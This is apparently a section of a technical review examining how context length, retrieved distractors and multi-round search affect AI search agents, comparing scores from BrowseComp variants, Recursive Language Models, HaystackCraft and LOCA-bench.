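A collection of 100,195 documents is tiny compared with the web. When Chen and colleagues added web pages to bring it to 9.8 million, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the embedding retriever and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. The paper calls this ten times more documents, but it is nearly 100 times more. This test is weak evidence about strong agents because Qwen3-32B hardly searched. *CORE* (2026) uses a version with 553 million documents and only the questions that those documents can fully support.

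### A long list of search results in one prompt

OpenAI created a static version of the same kind of task, BrowseComp Long Context. The model receives a question and a long list of relevant search results, and has to answer from them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives these scores:

| Model | 128,000-token version | 256,000-token version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 88.8% |
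| GPT-5 mini | 89.4% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 80.4% | 68.4% |
| o3 | 88.3% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.0% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 89.4% | 19.1% |

GPT-4.1's scores here are 8 and 18 points lower than its score with the BrowseComp-Plus evidence alone. Having to search lowered that score by 58 points, even with the better retriever. The comparison is rough because the questions and documents differ, and the announcement omits the number of questions and the proportion of irrelevant text. But the difference is large enough to suggest that GPT-4.1 was much better at picking evidence out of search results than at finding it.

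Scores also differ much less between models on the static version. GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.0%, 88.3% and 85.9% on the shorter static version, and 70.1%, 63.5% and 35.4% when searching BrowseComp-Plus with the same retriever. The models rank in the same order on both tests, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 4 points on the static version and about 35 points when searching. Three models are too few to establish a correlation.

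Newer models have improved only slightly on the static version, where little room for improvement remains. GPT-5.2 leads LLM Stats' *BrowseComp Long Context 128k* leaderboard with 92.0% and its *BrowseComp Long Context 256k* leaderboard with 89.8%. On ordinary BrowseComp, OpenAI reports 92.2% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol. The best agents of 2026 therefore do about as well as slightly older models did with the search results supplied. Because these scores come from different models, they don't show that having to search no longer lowers a model's score.

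### More searches and larger contexts

OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, tested Claude Opus 5 on BrowseComp with different limits on search turns. The model scored 35.8% with one turn, 66.5% with five and 89.0% with 25. Over this range, the benefit of the added evidence evidently far outweighed any harm from the added text.

Developers' own results are less useful for separating the two. LLM Reference, a site that collects scores, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 92.1% on BrowseComp, with an agent that summarised its history at 200,000 tokens and could take up to 500 steps. Its entry for LongCat-2.5 describes an agent that discards its history at 256,000 tokens and can work for up to 1,024 rounds. Each entry gives only one setting, so it does not show how the score would change if the same model kept more or less of its history.

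### A thousand documents outside the context window

A model can also receive a whole collection without reading all of it. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) used 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, each with 1,000 documents that included all the evidence. The documents totaled 6 to 11 million tokens. GPT-5 accepts only 272,000 tokens, so it scored 0% when the researchers tried to put everything in its prompt. Because this score resulted from overflow, it is not evidence of distraction.

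Their method keeps the documents outside the context window:

1. The system stores the input as a variable in a Python program and tells the model its length and how it begins.
2. The model writes code to examine it, for example by searching for a name or printing a section.
3. The system runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of the output.
4. The code can also send sections to another model, which reads them in its own context and returns a result.
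5. The cycle repeats until the model sets a final answer.

Steps of this kind gave much better results than keyword search or repeated summaries:

| Method | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with BM25 search | 51.0% | 12.7% |
| Reading the documents in turn and summarising | 70.5% | 38.0% |
| Code, without calls to another model | 88.0% | 46.0% |
| Code, with calls to another model | 91.3% | 44.7% |
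| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the documents in a file | 94.0% | 58.0% |

With 150 questions, the differences between GPT-5's last three scores could be due to chance. The smaller GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries in GPT-5's second row, so summarization might score higher with a stronger model. *Recursive Language Models* also reports a higher score for Qwen3-Coder, 68.7%, when the models it called could write code and make further calls.

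These prompts were probably easier to search than their size suggests. The researchers chose the other documents at random from about 100,000, so a prompt would contain, on average, less than one of the 76 hard distractors collected for its question. A search for a name or place in the question would often lead to the evidence. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) similarly has an agent search the full collection with terminal tools and no search index.

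Code alone is less helpful when nearly every line of the input matters. On OOLONG, which tests this kind of task, GPT-5 scored 44.0 on inputs of 131,000 tokens when it read them directly and 36.0 when it could only examine them with code. Letting it also call another model raised the score to 56.0.

### Retrieved distractors over several rounds

*Haystack Engineering* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares a static test with a simplified agent. Its benchmark, HaystackCraft, has 500 questions, each needing one to four Wikipedia articles. The static prompt always includes the needed articles and fills the remaining space with the other articles a retriever ranks highest. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer.

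All 12 models in the static test did worse as the prompt grew to 128,000 tokens. o4-mini scored 76.0 without distractors, 67.6 with distractors from BM25, and 67.0 with distractors from an embedding retriever. The embedding retriever's distractors were harder than BM25's for 11 of the 12 models, which fits the earlier evidence about better retrievers, but the differences were often small.

Reranking the results using links between Wikipedia articles raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 25.1 to 36.2, the paper's headline gain of 44%. Li and colleagues attribute such gains to distractors that are less harmful. But when they shuffled the articles, reranking raised Llama's score only from 28.8 to 33.2. More than half of the original gain may therefore have come from moving the needed articles to better positions.

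Order also mattered for some other models at this length. With the embedding retriever, Gemma-3-27B scored 49.0 with the articles in ranked order and 34.7 with them shuffled, while Llama-3.1-70B scored about the same either way.

In the agentic version, the model reads the articles, writes an analysis and rewrites the question. The system then retrieves a new set of articles for the rewritten question, and the model sees these with its earlier analyses. Here are the results on 100 questions with the embedding retriever:

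| Model | No distractors, 1 round → 3 rounds | 128,000 tokens, 1 round → 3 rounds | 128,000 tokens, free to stop before round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 → 71.2 | 71.7 → 65.5 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.9 → 39.6 | 70.1 → 37.9 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 → 67.3 | 68.5 → 51.4 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 74.6 → 69.6 | 63.3 → 63.2 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 → 49.3 | 55.6 → 41.6 | 54.3 |

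Li and colleagues describe the losses as cascading failures caused by distractors that the models generate themselves. The first column shows that the losses can occur without retrieved distractors. GPT-5 mini lost 40 points over three rounds when it received only the needed articles, more than it lost with a full prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro most clearly shows a combined effect of multiple rounds and retrieved distractors. It lost 9 points over three rounds without retrieved distractors and 17 with them, although with a sample of 100 questions the difference could be due to chance.

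The procedure may cause some of the loss. According to the paper's description, each round gives the model the latest version of the question, not the original. If a model rewrites a question badly, it may answer the wrong question in the last round. A normal browsing agent still has the original question in its context. The needed articles are also present from the first round, so further searches can add little, whereas in BrowseComp the first search rarely finds everything. The results therefore don't justify the paper's advice to prefer a larger context over more rounds when evidence is still missing.

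GPT-5 mini is also the paper's main example of a model whose static score doesn't predict its score over several rounds. The eight models still rank in a similar order on both scores. At 128,000 tokens with the embedding retriever, the rank correlation between one-round and three-round scores works out to about 0.76. Differences in the models' general ability could explain much of that correlation, and neither score involves browsing the open web.

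### The same task in a larger environment

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept an agent's instructions fixed and increased the amount of information the agent had to explore. The 15 tasks involve office software and databases. In one, the agent collects the details of final exams from emails and a university course system, then enters them in a spreadsheet. The researchers can enlarge this task by adding courses, announcements, emails and irrelevant details. They measure the environment's size as the number of tokens an agent would receive if it read all the relevant tool outputs.

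Each model made 75 attempts at each size, and a script checked whether the final result was completely correct:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

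These losses are much steeper than most of those the same generation of models showed on static tests, but a longer context is only one possible cause. A larger environment can also mean more work, and the scoring allows no mistakes. If an agent recorded each exam correctly 99% of the time, it would complete a list of 10 exams without a mistake in 90% of attempts, but a list of 100 in only 37%. Accuracy could therefore fall steeply even if the extra text did no harm.

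Some runs also overflowed the context window. Claude Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, but its runs in the 128,000-token environment averaged 433,000, so the system had to cut the oldest text. Gemini 3 Flash, which has a window of about a million tokens, averaged only 101,000 in the same environment, so it probably often finished without reading everything. For most models, runs stopped getting longer once the environment reached about 96,000 tokens.

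Zeng and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the text in the context. Clearing old tool results raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points for the three models tested. Letting the model write code that called the tools and returned only a final result raised accuracy more, from 38.7% to 49.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 10.7% to 24.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and shortened their runs. With 75 attempts, each score could be off by about ten points, but accuracy rose for all four models that used this method. Part of the gain may come from thoroughness, since a program can go through every page of a list without stopping early.

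### What a static test leaves out

In most static tests, the researcher ensures that the prompt contains the evidence. An agent chooses its own documents, so two agents with the same search tool can retrieve very different ones. Searching with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, GPT-5 found 79% of the BrowseComp-Plus evidence documents and GPT-4.1 found 37%. A difference between their scores therefore reflects both what they found and how well they read it.

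An agent's errors can also affect its later searches. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a question that depends on where John Dury died. A model that gets the place wrong may use it in its next query, which then retrieves more articles about that place. In a static test, the documents are fixed, so the same mistake could affect only the answer.

An agent's notes share the context window with the pages it retrieves and may influence it more than the pages do. In the masking experiments, agents gave over half their attention to their own earlier reasoning. An agent can also introduce errors when it copies a fact into its notes. In one LOCA-bench run, the agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Misleading notes may also partly explain HaystackCraft's losses without distractors, though the rewritten questions are an equally plausible cause.

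An agent can also reopen a page. In LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 made more tool calls than the other models, which Zeng and colleagues attribute largely to the need to recover text cut from their smaller windows. The code-based methods in *Recursive Language Models* keep the documents outside the context, so the model can return to any part of them. If an agent misses information because of its position in the context, it may then be able to recover it with an extra call rather than fail to answer correctly, provided that it realises it needs the page.

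Finally, an agent decides when it has read enough. One LOCA-bench task required the agent to list every shop product that met certain conditions. The agent fetched the first 100 products, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Search agents make a similar mistake when they give up with most of their context window unused. Stopping too late can also lower scores. In HaystackCraft, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.5 after one compulsory round and 51.4 after three. When it could choose when to stop, it scored 60.9.
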